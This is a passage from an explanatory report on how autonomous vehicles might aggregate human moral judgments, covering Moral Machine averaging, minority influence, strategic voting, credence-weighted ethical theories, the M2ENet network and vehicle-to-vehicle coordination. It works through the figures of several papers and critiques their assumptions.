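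However, both results apply to ballots generated by the averaged model, in which every voter is a copy of one average voter with some random noise. The averaging has already removed the disagreements that voting rules handle differently. In the three-voter example, the average scores imply that 84% of ballots favor swerving, so every rule picks it. Under the three voters' own models, support for staying is 84%, 84% and roughly zero, which averages 56%, so a majority vote would have kept the car in its lane.

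### What the accuracy figures measure

Noothigattu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial voters whose true vectors they had chosen themselves. With 20 voters, ten features and five options, the vectors learned from 30 comparisons per voter produced the same winner as the true vectors 84.3% of the time. This rose to 92.4% with 100 comparisons per voter. In a separate test of the averaging step, the averaged vector agreed with a Borda count over the individual voters up to 93.9% of the time.

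The averaging test on the Moral Machine data used 3,000 dilemmas. The averaged vector and the Borda count picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two options and 95.1% with ten. Cases like the three-voter example, which would count as errors here, are therefore uncommon, and averaging is a good shortcut for voting. But both methods use the fitted vectors, so the two-option figure could still be 98.2% if those vectors misrepresented the voters.

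Each voter's model may be poorly determined, because the average voter answered about 14 dilemmas and the model has 23 weights. Many different sets of weights will usually fit one person's answers perfectly. In a simulation with 20 features, even 30 comparisons per voter gave only 74.6% agreement. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge the shortage of data and point to later work that predicted people's answers better by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so that everyone else's data also informs each voter's model.

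They also expect much of the noise to cancel out. Their simulations support this, since doubling the number of artificial voters from 20 to 40 raised agreement from 84.3% to 89.3%. But averaging cannot remove an error that most voters share. If the forced choice created the preference for saving women, as Bigman and Gray's results suggest, it did so for a large share of the 1.3 million people, and the average includes that error.

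### How much a minority gets

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines how averaging affects people who disagree with most others. Its model has a majority and a minority, each with a single vector of weights shared by all its members. All vectors have length 1, so nobody gains influence by being more consistent. Only the direction of the average matters, because doubling every weight leaves the rankings unchanged.

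If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, two vectors disagree on a share of them equal to the angle between the vectors divided by 180°. Vectors 90° apart disagree half the time. The car sides with the minority in a dispute exactly when it departs from the majority, which gives

minority's share of disputes = angle(average, majority) / angle(minority, majority)

Suppose the first weight is for sparing pedestrians over passengers and the second is for sparing people who obey the law. The majority, 70% of the population, cares only about sparing pedestrians and has the vector (1, 0), while the minority cares only about obeying the law and has (0, 1). The average is 0.7 × (1, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 1) = (0.7, 0.3), which is 23.2° from the majority's vector. The minority therefore wins 23.2 / 90, or about 26%, of the disputes.

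If the minority also wants to put passengers first, its vector is (−0.87, 0.5), 150° from the majority's. The average becomes (0.44, 0.15), which is only 18.8° from the majority's vector, so the minority shifts the direction 18.8 / 150, or about 12.5%, of the way toward its own. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas they dispute | Disputes a 30% minority wins |
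|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% |
| 120° | 67% | 21.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% |

The share falls as the minority disagrees more with the majority, because opposite weights cancel. The minority's votes increasingly shorten the average weight vector instead of turning it, and at 180° they don't turn it at all.

Whether 26% is too little depends on the standard. If these two groups voted on each dispute separately, the minority would lose every time, so averaging gives it more influence than majority rule would. If everyone is certain of their answers, the accuracy test that Noothigattu and colleagues used would count each dispute the minority wins as a mistake. They wanted averaging to imitate an election, while Feffer and colleagues fault it for falling short of proportional influence, and no rule can meet both standards. The exact percentages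 also depend on dilemmas being spread evenly, which is unlikely in real crashes.

### When voters misreport

The analysis so far assumes that everyone reports honestly. Feffer and colleagues next treated the two groups as players in a game, each free to report any vector of length 1. A pure-strategy equilibrium is a pair of non-randomized reports where neither group could do better by changing only its own. The researchers proved that whenever such an equilibrium exists, the majority wins every dispute.

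In the 90° example, the majority can report (0.90, −0.43), pretending that it would rather spare jaywalkers. Its 70% share contributes (0.63, −0.30) to the average, and the minority contributes (0, 0.30). The second weights cancel, so the average points in the majority's true direction. The minority can do no better than report truthfully, and its share of disputes drops from 26% to zero.

The minority cannot do the same. A 30% group can turn the average at most arcsin(0.3 / 0.7), or 25.4°, away from the majority's report. If the majority reports honestly, the minority's best lie raises its share from 26% to 28% when the groups' true vectors are 90° apart, and from 12.5% to 17% when they are 150° apart. At 154.6° or more, there is no pure-strategy equilibrium. Whatever the two groups report, one of them can gain by changing its report, so the theory does not predict where the average will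 end up.

Visitors to the Moral Machine were playing an online game and had little reason to lie. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that groups would not need to conspire, since every member who knew the group sizes and the direction of the average would arrive at the same lie alone. That would be hard for one voter among 1.3 million, so an organized campaign seems more likely. If the next survey were going to determine how cars behave, a motorists' association could tell its members to save the passengers every time.

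When there are few raters, a single person can change the result by lying, which is a risk for driving prototypes that learn from only a handful of people. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two raters. Action a is worth 0.5 to each of them, while action b is worth 0.75 to the first and nothing to the second. A system that maximizes the total picks a. If the first rater pretends that a is worth nothing, the reported totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b, and the system switches to b. The paper also proves that with k raters, any method that never rewards lying can in the worst case deliver only 1/k of the achievable benefit.

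### Medians and lotteries

One defense against exaggeration is to take the median of the voters' weights for each feature. A voter above the median gains nothing by reporting a higher number. But when 70% of people have the weight vector (1, 0), the median is (1, 0), and the minority loses every dispute even if everyone is honest. Kleine Buening and colleagues do better with a cautious version of the median, which gives raters little reason to lie and approaches the best policy as the number of raters and the amount of data increase. However, their proof relies on the median being close to the mean, which isn't the case in a population divided into two camps.

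Random dictatorship picks one voter at random and follows that person's vector. A 30% minority then wins 30% of disputes on average, and nobody has a reason to lie, since any voter's report might be the one that counts. In theory, this fixes every problem Feffer and colleagues found with averaging, but they hesitate to recommend it. They cite earlier theorists who objected that it leaves too much to chance and is poorly suited to "momentous social decisions."

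If a single lottery selected one person's preferences for the whole fleet, those preferences would decide every crash. A new draw for each crash would be fairer over time, but two identical crashes could then end differently, and someone would have to explain that to a family. A preference vector fitted to only 14 answers is also mostly guesswork. Averaging many people's vectors removes much of the resulting error, whereas a lottery leaves all the error in the one vector it selects.

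### Pooled raters in RLHF

Most RLHF systems pool their raters from the start, so they never have separate vectors to average or draw from. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the standard procedure still amounts to a vote, ranking options as a Borda count would. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds that RLHF would then have Borda's weaknesses, such as a winner that can change when someone adds near-copies of an existing option. A driving dataset with many slightly different left swerves could have this problem.

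If every voter's β scores outcome A above outcome B, the average β does too, because the average of several positive gaps is positive. But a single reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can rank B above A even when everyone prefers A. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) shows this for a linear reward, in a setting where each voter has a weight vector, much as in the Moral Machine system. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, found that it can still happen with more flexible models, specifically polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks.

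Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the failure to a limit on the model's weights. Disagreement among voters keeps the weights from growing large, and the comparisons that are most common or involve the biggest differences determine how the limited weight is divided among the factors. The model can therefore fail to reflect a small difference on which everyone agrees. In an idealized setting, they could restore unanimity for linear models by spreading the comparisons evenly over all directions. The Moral Machine's comparisons were far from evenly spread, since most of them tested a few chosen factors.

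Kim and colleagues wanted a rule that gives each group influence in proportion to its size. Random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of a randomly selected rater, does this, but it can't be computed from pooled pairwise comparisons. Suppose half the raters in one population prefer hitting a wall to hitting a cyclist, and a cyclist to a pedestrian, while the other half rank the three in reverse. In a second population, half rank them cyclist, wall, pedestrian, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so the pooled data are identical, even though hitting the cyclist is nobody's first choice in the first population and half the raters' first choice in the second.

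Their substitute finds each option's lowest share of support in any head-to-head comparison, which is the largest share of raters who could have it as their first choice. It then picks options with probabilities proportional to those shares, so if raters split 70–30 between two options, the policy chooses them 70% and 30% of the time. In a test on film rankings, standard RLHF's picks beat a randomly chosen film in 78% of comparisons, but some groups had no chance of getting their favorite. The proportional rule won only 60%, but on average even the worst-served group's favorite came up about half as often as the group's size would warrant.

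*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with several, chosen so that, for any pair of options, the share of models that score the first higher roughly matches the share of raters who prefer it. Procaccia also worked on the Moral Machine system, whose designers had already suggested replacing the single average with a small mixture. Drawing one model at random for each decision resembles random dictatorship, but it suits a car better because each model is based on many people's answers and developers can remove extreme models without losing much accuracy. The crash outcome would still depend on a random draw, and Halpern and colleagues recommend drawing mainly for creative work such as writing stories.

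Chatbots can avoid averaging more easily than cars can, by giving different people different answers. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for this because averaging suppresses minority views. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to test a method that serves each group according to its own tastes. For the worst-off group, the best single mix of coffees would have been only 1.08 times as satisfying as what it received, compared with 1.28 times under a method that ignored groups. But a car makes one choice for everyone in a crash, so a rule based on its owner's preferences would also determine whether a pedestrian lives or dies.

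### Vetoes and deliberation

All these rules combine preferences without accounting for whether people find the winning option acceptable. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask voters to rank the options and say which ones they could accept. One of their rules gives minorities a veto in proportion to their size. For example, a group of 30% of voters can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it.

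This veto would do little in an emergency. With three possible actions, only two of the three, or 67%, can rank above the worst, so the 30% group can't block any of them. The veto makes more sense at the design stage, when there are dozens of possible rules for the car. A minority could then reject the rule it finds most abhorrent, such as one that gives executives priority, and the majority could choose among the rest. The Moral Machine's data could not support this directly, because nobody asked visitors what they would accept.

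Feffer and colleagues doubt that any formula can reconcile conflicting values, and want stakeholders to debate those values as well as vote. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive donated kidneys, reaches a similar view. Its participants reasoned in such varied ways that simple models of their reasoning were inaccurate, and a combination of inaccurate models cannot represent anyone. The study suggests citizens' assemblies, where a selected group discusses the issue and tries to agree on a policy.

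Some of the Moral Machine system's designers later used their method to decide which organizations should receive donated food in Pittsburgh. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff. Many answered up to 100 comparisons, and the resulting models predicted their answers with roughly 90% accuracy. Informed voters with time to think seem to produce better data. However, a food charity can invite everyone with a stake to take part, which would be impractical for autonomous vehicles because their crashes can affect anyone who crosses a road.

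An assembly could deliberate over which features to include before averaging sets their weights. Noothigattu and colleagues themselves questioned whether gender and profession belong among the features, and an assembly could remove them. They also hoped to add ethical and legal principles over time and use the vote only where those principles give no answer. A minority that would win 12.5% of disputes under averaging could argue its case while the list of features was still open.

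## Using human judgments to weigh ethical theories against each other

The voting system built on the Moral Machine learned from voters how much weight to give every feature of the victims, including gender and profession. In a design from Texas State University, ethical theories score the vehicle's possible actions, and people's answers to the same survey determine only how much each theory counts. The design, described in *Human Preferences in Moral Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* by Thapa, Griffith and Rathore, adapts a method that *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) proposed for software whose designers are unsure which ethical theory is right.

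### Adding up the scores

The Texas State design uses two theories. Under utilitarianism, whether an action is right depends on its total effect on people's well-being, measured here by the number of people harmed. Under deontology, it depends on whether the action breaks a moral rule, which the experiments represent by counting only harm that the vehicle causes by acting. The designers also give each theory a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1, and the credences add up to 1.

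Thapa and colleagues wrote the scores into the program by hand. The vehicle is heading for X people and can swerve into a smaller group, one person in one dilemma and two in the other.

| Dilemma | Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One against X | Swerve into the one | −1 | −1 |
| One against X | Stay and hit X | −X | 0 |
| Two against X | Swerve into the two | −2 | −1 |
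| Two against X | Stay and hit X | −X | 0 |

The deontological score for swerving is −1 in both dilemmas because the rule forbids killing by acting, however many people die.

The simplest way to combine the theories is to multiply each score by the theory's credence and add the results. Let c be the credence in utilitarianism and 1 − c the credence in deontology. In the one-against-X dilemma, swerving scores −c − (1 − c) = −1 and staying scores −Xc. The vehicle therefore swerves when c is greater than 1/X, which is 20% with five people ahead. When there are two people in the other path, swerving scores −2c − (1 − c) = −1 − c, and the vehicle swerves when c is greater than 1/(X − 1), which is 25% with five people ahead.

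These thresholds depend on an arbitrary choice of units. A utilitarian −1 stands for one person harmed, while a deontological −1 stands for one broken rule, and nobody knows how to convert one into the other. If a programmer multiplies all the deontological scores by ten, deontology still ranks the actions in the same order, but the credence in utilitarianism needed to swerve away from five people and into one rises from 20% to 71%. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore wanted each theory's influence to depend on its credence, not on the size of its scores. They called this "proportional say" and tried two kinds of voting to achieve it.

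### Nash voting and variance voting

In Nash voting, a separate neural network represents each theory and casts votes for or against each action. Every network has the same limit on its total votes. The software multiplies each network's votes by its theory's credence, and the action with the highest total wins. The networks train against each other, and each learns to vote in the way that leads to the best outcome by its own theory's scores.

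If there is only one decision to make, a network gains nothing by saving votes, so each one puts its whole budget on the action it rates highest. The theory with more than half the credence then wins whether X is 2 or 200. Ecoffet and Lehman called this flaw stakes insensitivity. The problem was less severe when the agent faced two dilemmas in a row on one budget, because the networks learned to save votes in case the next dilemma was more serious.

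Nash voting also misses compromises. In one test, the agent could push a large man in front of a trolley (−1 for utilitarianism, −4 for deontology), divert the trolley into two people (−2 and −1), or do nothing and let it hit X people (−X and 0). With X = 5 and equal credences, the weighted scores are −2.5 for pushing, −1.5 for diverting and −2.5 for doing nothing, so diverting is the obvious compromise. Apart from minor artifacts, Nash voting never chose it, because it scored highest under neither theory.

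Variance voting removes the tactics. The software computes each theory's votes directly from its scores:

vote of theory i for action a = (Q_i(a) − μ_i) / σ_i

Here Q_i(a) is the expected total score under theory i from action a onward, μ_i is the average of these scores over the available actions, and σ_i is the typical spread of the theory's scores across the situations the agent meets. Multiplying every deontological score by ten also multiplies σ by ten, so the votes stay the same. The software then weights the votes by credence and picks the action with the highest total.

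Ecoffet and Lehman drew X evenly between 1 and 10 during training. In the one-against-X dilemma, the utilitarian gap between the two actions is X − 1, with a root mean square of about 5.2. The deontological gap is always 1. If only the moment of choice matters, the vehicle swerves when c(X − 1)/5.2 exceeds 1 − c, which gives the last column below.

| People ahead (X) | Weighted sum | Weighted sum, deontology × 10 | Nash voting | Variance voting |
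|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 33% | 83% | 50% | 72% |
| 4 | 25% | 77% | 50% | 63% |
| 5 | 20% | 71% | 50% | 57% |

*Utilitarian credence needed before the vehicle swerves into one person.*

Variance voting responds to the number of people at risk, but its result can depend on options that no theory would choose. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action that scored −300 for utilitarianism and −10 for deontology. Neither theory would ever select it, yet in many cases adding it changed the agent's choice from switching to doing nothing. The −300 widens the spread of the utilitarian scores, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on every other action. With five people ahead, the credence in utilitarianism needed to swerve rises from 57% to about 89%. On a road, the equivalent would be a vehicle that stops swerving because driving into a crowded bus stop has been added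 to its list of options. Engineers could delete options that every theory rejects, but the problem returns if a theory with even a tiny credence favours one of them.

### From clicks to credences

Ecoffet and Lehman let the designer choose the credences, either from their own beliefs or by surveying the people affected. Their networks take the credences as an input, so the designer can change the credences without retraining. Thapa and colleagues based theirs on data from the Moral Machine.

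They picked dilemmas that set one person against two to five, and two people against larger groups. They counted swerving to save the larger group as a utilitarian answer and staying in the lane as a deontological one. They fitted the Bradley-Terry model separately for each pair of group sizes and used the resulting strengths to set the credences.

With only two options, the Bradley-Terry model adds nothing to a simple count. If 760 of 1,000 visitors save the larger group, the fitted strengths convert back to a probability of 0.76. The model is useful for placing many options on one scale, which is not possible when each pair is fitted separately.

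Separate fitting also produces a different credence in utilitarianism for every value of X. This is odd because a utilitarian prefers saving two people over one as firmly as saving five over one. If more visitors swerve when five lives are at stake, the more likely explanation is that they weigh the number of lives against a reluctance to swerve, which larger numbers more often outweigh. The number of people then counts twice in the Texas State design, once in the score of −X and again in the credence.

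### What the trained agents did

Thapa and colleagues trained their agents in Ecoffet and Lehman's grid world, where an agent can divert a trolley by reaching a switch in time. With credences from the survey, the agent using Nash voting diverted the trolley into one person whenever two or more people were on the main track, whether it faced a single dilemma or two in a row.

Variance voting gave the same answer for three, four and five people, but with two people on the main track the agent did nothing. The table suggests why. About 76% of all Moral Machine choices between larger and smaller groups spared the larger one. If the credences were near that figure, they would exceed the thresholds for three or more people but not the 84% needed for two. That threshold depends on the group sizes in the training scenarios. If X had ranged only from 1 to 5, it would have been about 70%, and the agent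 would probably have saved the two people.

In the two-against-X dilemma, the agent diverted the trolley only when there were more than three people on the main track under Nash voting, or more than two under variance voting. Thapa and colleagues attribute the change from the one-against-X dilemma to the different scores. That can't be the whole explanation for Nash voting, which doesn't depend on the size of the gap and should follow whichever theory has the higher credence. Imperfect training is a plausible cause. Ecoffet and Lehman often had trouble getting Nash voting to converge, and for unstable runs they chose by eye the plot that best represented the equilibrium.

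Thapa and colleagues conclude that survey-based credences bring the agent's decisions close to people's. They compared it with agents given random credences, which diverted the trolley roughly half the time under Nash voting. But in a single dilemma, Nash voting follows the theory with the majority of credence, and each theory's credence is the share of people who chose the option it recommends. The agent therefore agrees with the majority by design, and a program that looked up the survey result would do the same without reinforcement learning. Variance voting, which the researchers consider the better method, went against most visitors when two people were at risk.

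They also dropped the option of pushing the large man because they considered it too unrealistic for traffic. This is reasonable, but it leaves only two actions, so their experiments could not show whether either method finds a compromise. The grid does not include speed, weather or road surface, and every collision is certain to cause harm. Thapa and colleagues list speed, weather, road quality and degrees of risk as things to add later.

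*Integrating Justice Theory into Moral Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles*, a follow-up by Pradhan, Hoover and colleagues from the same group, added justice as a third theory. It ignores age, gender and status but subtracts a point for harming someone who is crossing legally. The researchers tested it in dilemmas that set either a jaywalker or an animal against a group of lawful pedestrians. Nash voting still failed to distinguish between small and large groups, and they too preferred variance voting. They again set the scores by hand, including the penalty for harming lawful pedestrians, although the Moral Machine had asked people about this. They still used a flat grid world and planned a three-dimensional simulation next.

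### Is a popular theory a credible one?

The design treats the share of people who choose an option as the credence of the corresponding theory, which assumes that each choice shows which theory a person holds. But a Moral Machine visitor who stayed in the lane and killed three jaywalkers to spare one lawful pedestrian may have cared only about the crossing signal, and the choice still counts toward deontology. Across the whole survey, visitors had only a slight preference for staying on course, so many of the "deontological" answers probably had nothing to do with a rule against causing harm.

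Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus (2021) handle this step more carefully in *Computer Says I Don't Know*. They look for a small number of groups whose members make similar trade-offs over many choices and estimate each group's size and preferences together. They also say explicitly that they redefine credence as the probability that a randomly chosen member of the population holds the theory. They illustrate the method with policy choices rather than crashes, but it would suit the Moral Machine better than labelling single answers, provided each visitor answered enough dilemmas.

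Even a perfectly accurate survey would not measure how likely an ethical theory is to be true. A popular film could raise support for utilitarianism from 60% to 80% without anyone learning anything about ethics. Weighting theories by survey shares is easier to justify on grounds of fairness, since people who must live with the vehicles arguably deserve a say in proportion to their numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman's definition fits this reading, because it describes credence as the fraction of an imagined electorate that favours a theory. But if the aim is fairness, Nash voting is a poor choice for isolated crashes, because 51% of the electorate gets its way every time.

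The weights can also come from other sources. According to Pradhan and colleagues, an earlier proposal by Kyle Bogosian bases credences on expert opinion. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) replaces credences with a ranking of theories, which needs no exact percentages, but someone must still decide the order.

Fixed credences are also a problem for a moving vehicle. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, point out that surveys present generic dilemmas with known consequences. A person who trusts utilitarian reasoning when five deaths are certain may trust it much less when a computer can only estimate them. They therefore propose adjusting each theory's weight for each action, according to how reliably the machine can apply the theory to that action.

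Surprisingly, their adjustment can select an action that both theories rank lower. Suppose two actions score 10 and 9 under utilitarianism, and 2 and 1 under deontology. With equal weights, the first action wins by 6 to 5. If the forecast for the first action is so unreliable that utilitarianism's weight for it falls to 0.1, its total drops to 2.8 and the second action wins with its unchanged total of 5. Szabo and Modgil accept such results as a drawback of taking context seriously, and compare them to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the combined data. An engineer might reasonably prefer to put the uncertainty into the scores themselves, as Goodall's formula does, and leave the credences unchanged.

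### The patent application

Two of the Texas State design's creators have since applied to patent a broader version. *Integrating Human and AI Preferences in Autonomous Vehicles* (Rathore and Griffith, 2026) describes a method for controlling an actual vehicle. The application, assigned to Texas State University, was filed on 6 November 2025 and published on 7 May 2026. It is not a granted patent, and its claims describe what the inventors want to protect, which they have not necessarily shown to work.

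The broadest claim covers obtaining human judgments collected through a Moral Machine framework, training a reinforcement learning agent on them, and controlling the vehicle by carrying out the agent's preferred action. The abstract gives steering and braking as examples. Narrower claims add the Bradley-Terry model, hand-set severity scores for the two theories, and credences used in either a reward function or a vote. Another claim adds a language model that simulates moral reasoning.

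None of the 20 claims mentions speed, stopping distance or errors in what the sensors detect. They also do not limit which of the survey's features the agent may learn from, so the broadest claim would cover a vehicle that learned to spare executives over homeless people.

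## Human feedback for connected vehicles in the Beijing M2ENet system

The voting system and the Texas State agents both assume that a vehicle decides alone while everyone else on the road behaves as the scenario dictates. *Ethical Alignment Decision Making for Connected Autonomous Vehicle in Traffic Dilemmas* (Gao, Luan et al., 2024), from the Beijing Institute of Technology and partner institutions, applies RLHF to connected vehicles, which exchange data. It uses a neural network called M2ENet, short for multiscale multimodal ethical network.

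### Where the feedback enters the network

The paper's abstract outlines three parts. The first turns raw data into features, the numbers that summarize a scene. It gets features of shape from sensor data and features of movement, presumably including speed and direction, from signal data. The network combines different kinds of data ("multimodal") and examines them at several levels of detail ("multiscale"). A coarse view might show a blocked lane, while a finer one might show a child's legs below a parked van.

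The second part is the policy network, which chooses the action. It contains an "ethical alignment factor" that adjusts the features to fit human feedback. The abstract gives no formula for this factor, but it could plausibly be a set of weights. In that case, if raters kept objecting to manoeuvres that endangered cyclists, the factor would give the features describing a cyclist more influence over the choice. The third part, a "coupled ethical module", also uses human feedback and is meant to make the network's information about interactions more accurate. It may represent how one road user's movement changes the danger to another.

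If that reading of the alignment factor is right, M2ENet differs from standard RLHF, where human judgments affect the policy only through the reward model's scores. In M2ENet, they would also change how the policy represents the scene. That could save training time, because the policy would not have to learn by trial and error that cyclists matter. But mistakes would be harder to trace, because an engineer whose vehicle ignored a wheelchair user would have to check the reward score, the alignment factor and the module.

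Gao and colleagues want vehicles to follow broader moral frameworks as well as "value-neutral human preferences". However, their abstract mentions only human feedback as a source of ethics, so whether the vehicles learn those frameworks depends largely on what the raters were asked. If raters only chose between two pictures, their answers would provide more of the preferences that the researchers hoped to go beyond. The abstract omits the questions, the number of raters, the loss function, and the systems used for comparison.

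### The 45.06% figure

The researchers tested M2ENet on three traffic dilemmas, which the abstract does not describe. In simulation, its decisions matched human preferences more closely, though the abstract does not specify what they were compared with. In the hardware-in-the-loop tests, the "average percentage of ethical bias weights" fell by 45.06% after 150 training episodes (an episode is normally one run through a scenario).

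The abstract doesn't define ethical bias weights or give their starting level. If they started at 60%, a relative fall of 45.06% would leave about 33%, while a fall of 45.06 percentage points would leave about 15%. The most natural guess is that the weights measure how far the policy departs from the human feedback. In that case, the fall shows only that the policy followed the feedback more closely after training.

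A very crude policy could produce a similar figure. Suppose an untrained policy picks at random among three actions, so it disagrees with the raters 67% of the time. During training it learns to always brake in its lane, regardless of who is on the road, and the raters happen to prefer that in 63% of cases. Disagreement drops to 37%, a relative fall of about 45%.

Showing anything beyond fit to the training judgments would require testing against judgments not used in training, ideally made by other people about a fourth dilemma. Running the test on real hardware is no substitute for this, and the 45.06% figure doesn't measure response time or collisions.

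### A second car that makes room

The abstract also doesn't describe what the vehicles send each other, or whether more than one of them makes a choice. If a second vehicle can respond, there may be no dilemma. *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles* (Németh, 2023) criticizes trolley-style models for leaving out such responses, and argues that coordination can make the best available outcome much less harmful.

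Suppose car A is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when a child steps out 12 metres ahead. Braking at 7.5 m/s², A needs 15 metres to stop, so it hits the child at about 24 km/h. A could instead swerve into the opposite lane, where car B is 50 metres away and approaching, also at 15 m/s. The tyres must now steer as well as brake, so A slows at only 5 m/s². It needs three seconds and 22.5 metres to stop, and whether the two cars collide depends on what B does.

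| What B does | Distance B travels | Distance both cars need | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed while A stops | 45 m | 67.5 m | Head-on crash |
| Detects the swerve and brakes after 1 s | 30 m | 52.5 m | Crash at a closing speed of just under 30 km/h |
| Receives A's message and brakes after 0.2 s | 18 m | 40.5 m | Both stop, 9.5 m apart |

Without a message, A's software has to weigh the child against the people in both cars. The prompt message removes the need for that choice, but not if the cars start only 35 metres apart.

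Messages can also reveal a hazard earlier. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, tested a simulated car that receives reports from roadside sensors and other cars. Its planner proposes many paths and speeds, and a separate program replaces the planner's choice if the shared reports show that it is too risky. In 303 episodes, the planner's choice was too risky because of road users that only the roadside unit had reported. The car's own sensors confirmed the conflict within six seconds in 73% of these episodes, typically 1.4 seconds after the roadside report. At 54 km/h, a car travels 21 metres in 1.4 seconds, which is more than A needed to stop.

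In 72 staged scenarios, Li and colleagues hid every pedestrian from the car's own sensors. The planner alone collided in 50 scenarios, and the full system in 19. In other tests with several connected cars, 21 of 175 cars hit another vehicle when they shared no messages, compared with 8 when they did. These reductions in collisions involved no moral judgments, and they probably protect a child hidden behind a van more than any refinement of the reward model would.

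### Braking less to save the car behind

In *Ethical V2X* (vehicle-to-everything communication), Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel (2023) worked out a case in which a car has to brake gently in an emergency. Three cars drive in a line at 20, 18 and 20 m/s, with gaps of 12 and 10 metres. The first brakes for an obstacle and stops after 33.3 metres, so the second has 45.3 metres to stop. The second car travels 9 of those metres before its brakes come on, and must then decelerate at 4.46 m/s² or more to avoid a collision.

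The third car, which starts braking later still, needs 49.3 metres to stop. The second car must therefore travel at least 39.3 metres before stopping to leave enough room, so it can't brake harder than 5.34 m/s². Any braking rate between the two limits avoids both crashes. If the second car braked fully, at 7 m/s², it would avoid the car in front but be hit from behind. To calculate the safe range, it needs data on how hard the third car can brake and when it will start, which are far easier to get from a message than from a camera.

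When no safe range exists, the second car's braking determines which crash happens and how severe it is. Sidorenko and colleagues measure a car's harm as the closing speed multiplied by the other car's share of their combined mass. If a one-tonne car and a four-tonne van collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s, the harm is 8 for the car and 2 for the van. The two harms always sum to the closing speed, so a rule that minimizes their unweighted total doesn't account for how the harm is divided or how many people are in each vehicle.

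The formula allows a weight for each vehicle's "importance", but the researchers leave the choice of weights to others. In Halmstad University's *Solving traffic challenges with communicating cars* (2024), Sidorenko gives the example of cars that carry different numbers of passengers and cooperate to save the most people. Human feedback could help set such weights, but raters might favour some passengers for reasons a designer should reject.

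In *How to Brake?*, Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg (2025) trained the middle car's policy by reinforcement learning, with a hand-written reward and no human feedback. In 10,000 simulated emergencies with gaps of 5 to 10 metres, full braking led to a crash 94% of the time, and the best constant braking 85% of the time. The learned policies, combined with a check that switched to constant braking when that was expected to cause less harm, reduced the crash rate to about 59%. Average harm was 83% lower than with full braking.

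The researchers trained policies with two algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic, using the same reward. In one scenario, the PPO policy sped up at first and kept more distance from the car behind, while the soft actor-critic policy slowed through most of the scenario and kept more distance from the car in front. The choice of training algorithm can therefore affect who bears the risk, even though it looks purely technical. Raters who had approved the reward would never have seen that choice.

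### Late and false messages

In the example of the child, A's plan works only if B starts braking within 0.83 seconds. If A repeats its warning every tenth of a second and half the messages are lost at random, the chance that the first eight all fail is 0.4%. But a lorry that blocks one radio message will probably block the next, so the real risk could be much higher.

*Cooperation for Ethical Autonomous Driving* (Sidorenko, Thunberg and Vinel, 2024) examines lost warnings in the three-car case. The cars agree in advance when each will start braking after a warning. If the third car misses the warning, the second still brakes gently to leave room for the third, which has not begun to slow down. If the second car misses it, the third still waits until the agreed moment and loses time it could have used to brake. Sidorenko and colleagues therefore require that coordination cause no more expected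 harm than immediate braking would.

In one simulation, coordination raised the chance of avoiding any crash from 15% to 94%. In another, it never prevented a crash, whereas immediate full braking did so 1.8% of the time. A designer who counted only crash-free outcomes would wrongly choose braking in the second simulation, even though coordination kept total harm below a chosen limit in 88.7% of cases, compared with 1.8% for braking.

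False messages are harder to deal with, because a warning is most useful when the receiving car can't see the hazard and so can't check the warning. Li and colleagues assume ideal communication, and their system treats other cars' reports about themselves as certain, such as a report that a car is standing still or will brake to a stop. In the example, A would swerve into B's lane because of a message that B was braking, even if a hacker had sent it.

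Ordinary self-interest could also produce false messages. When two cars' paths cross, the system of Li and colleagues gives priority to the one with the earlier estimated arrival, so an owner could gain priority by making the car overstate its speed. If braking depended on passenger numbers, an owner might set the car to report five people when it carried one. Feffer and colleagues found that voters have the same incentive to misreport their moral preferences, but car owners would benefit immediately.

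### When two moral policies meet

Truthful, timely messages do not determine the outcome if the vehicles follow different moral rules. *Ethical Dilemmas in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Yew, 2019) describes four pedestrians stranded on a highway between two approaching cars. Each car can pull left, drive straight or pull right into a bus. The table lists who dies under each combination of moves.

| | B pulls left | B drives straight | B pulls right |
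|---|---|---|---|
| **A pulls left** | Pedestrians | People in A and B | People in B and its bus |
| **A drives straight** | People in A and B | Pedestrians | People in B and its bus |
| **A pulls right** | People in A and its bus | People in A and its bus | People in both cars and both buses |

In 2016 a Mercedes-Benz manager suggested that the company's cars should give priority to saving the people inside, a position the company later withdrew. If A follows this rule, its manufacturer's policy changes the choice facing B, a car from another manufacturer. A can never pull right, because that would certainly kill its passengers, so A can no longer hit a bus and spare the pedestrians. B can still guarantee that the pedestrians live, but only by killing its own passengers and some of those in the bus.

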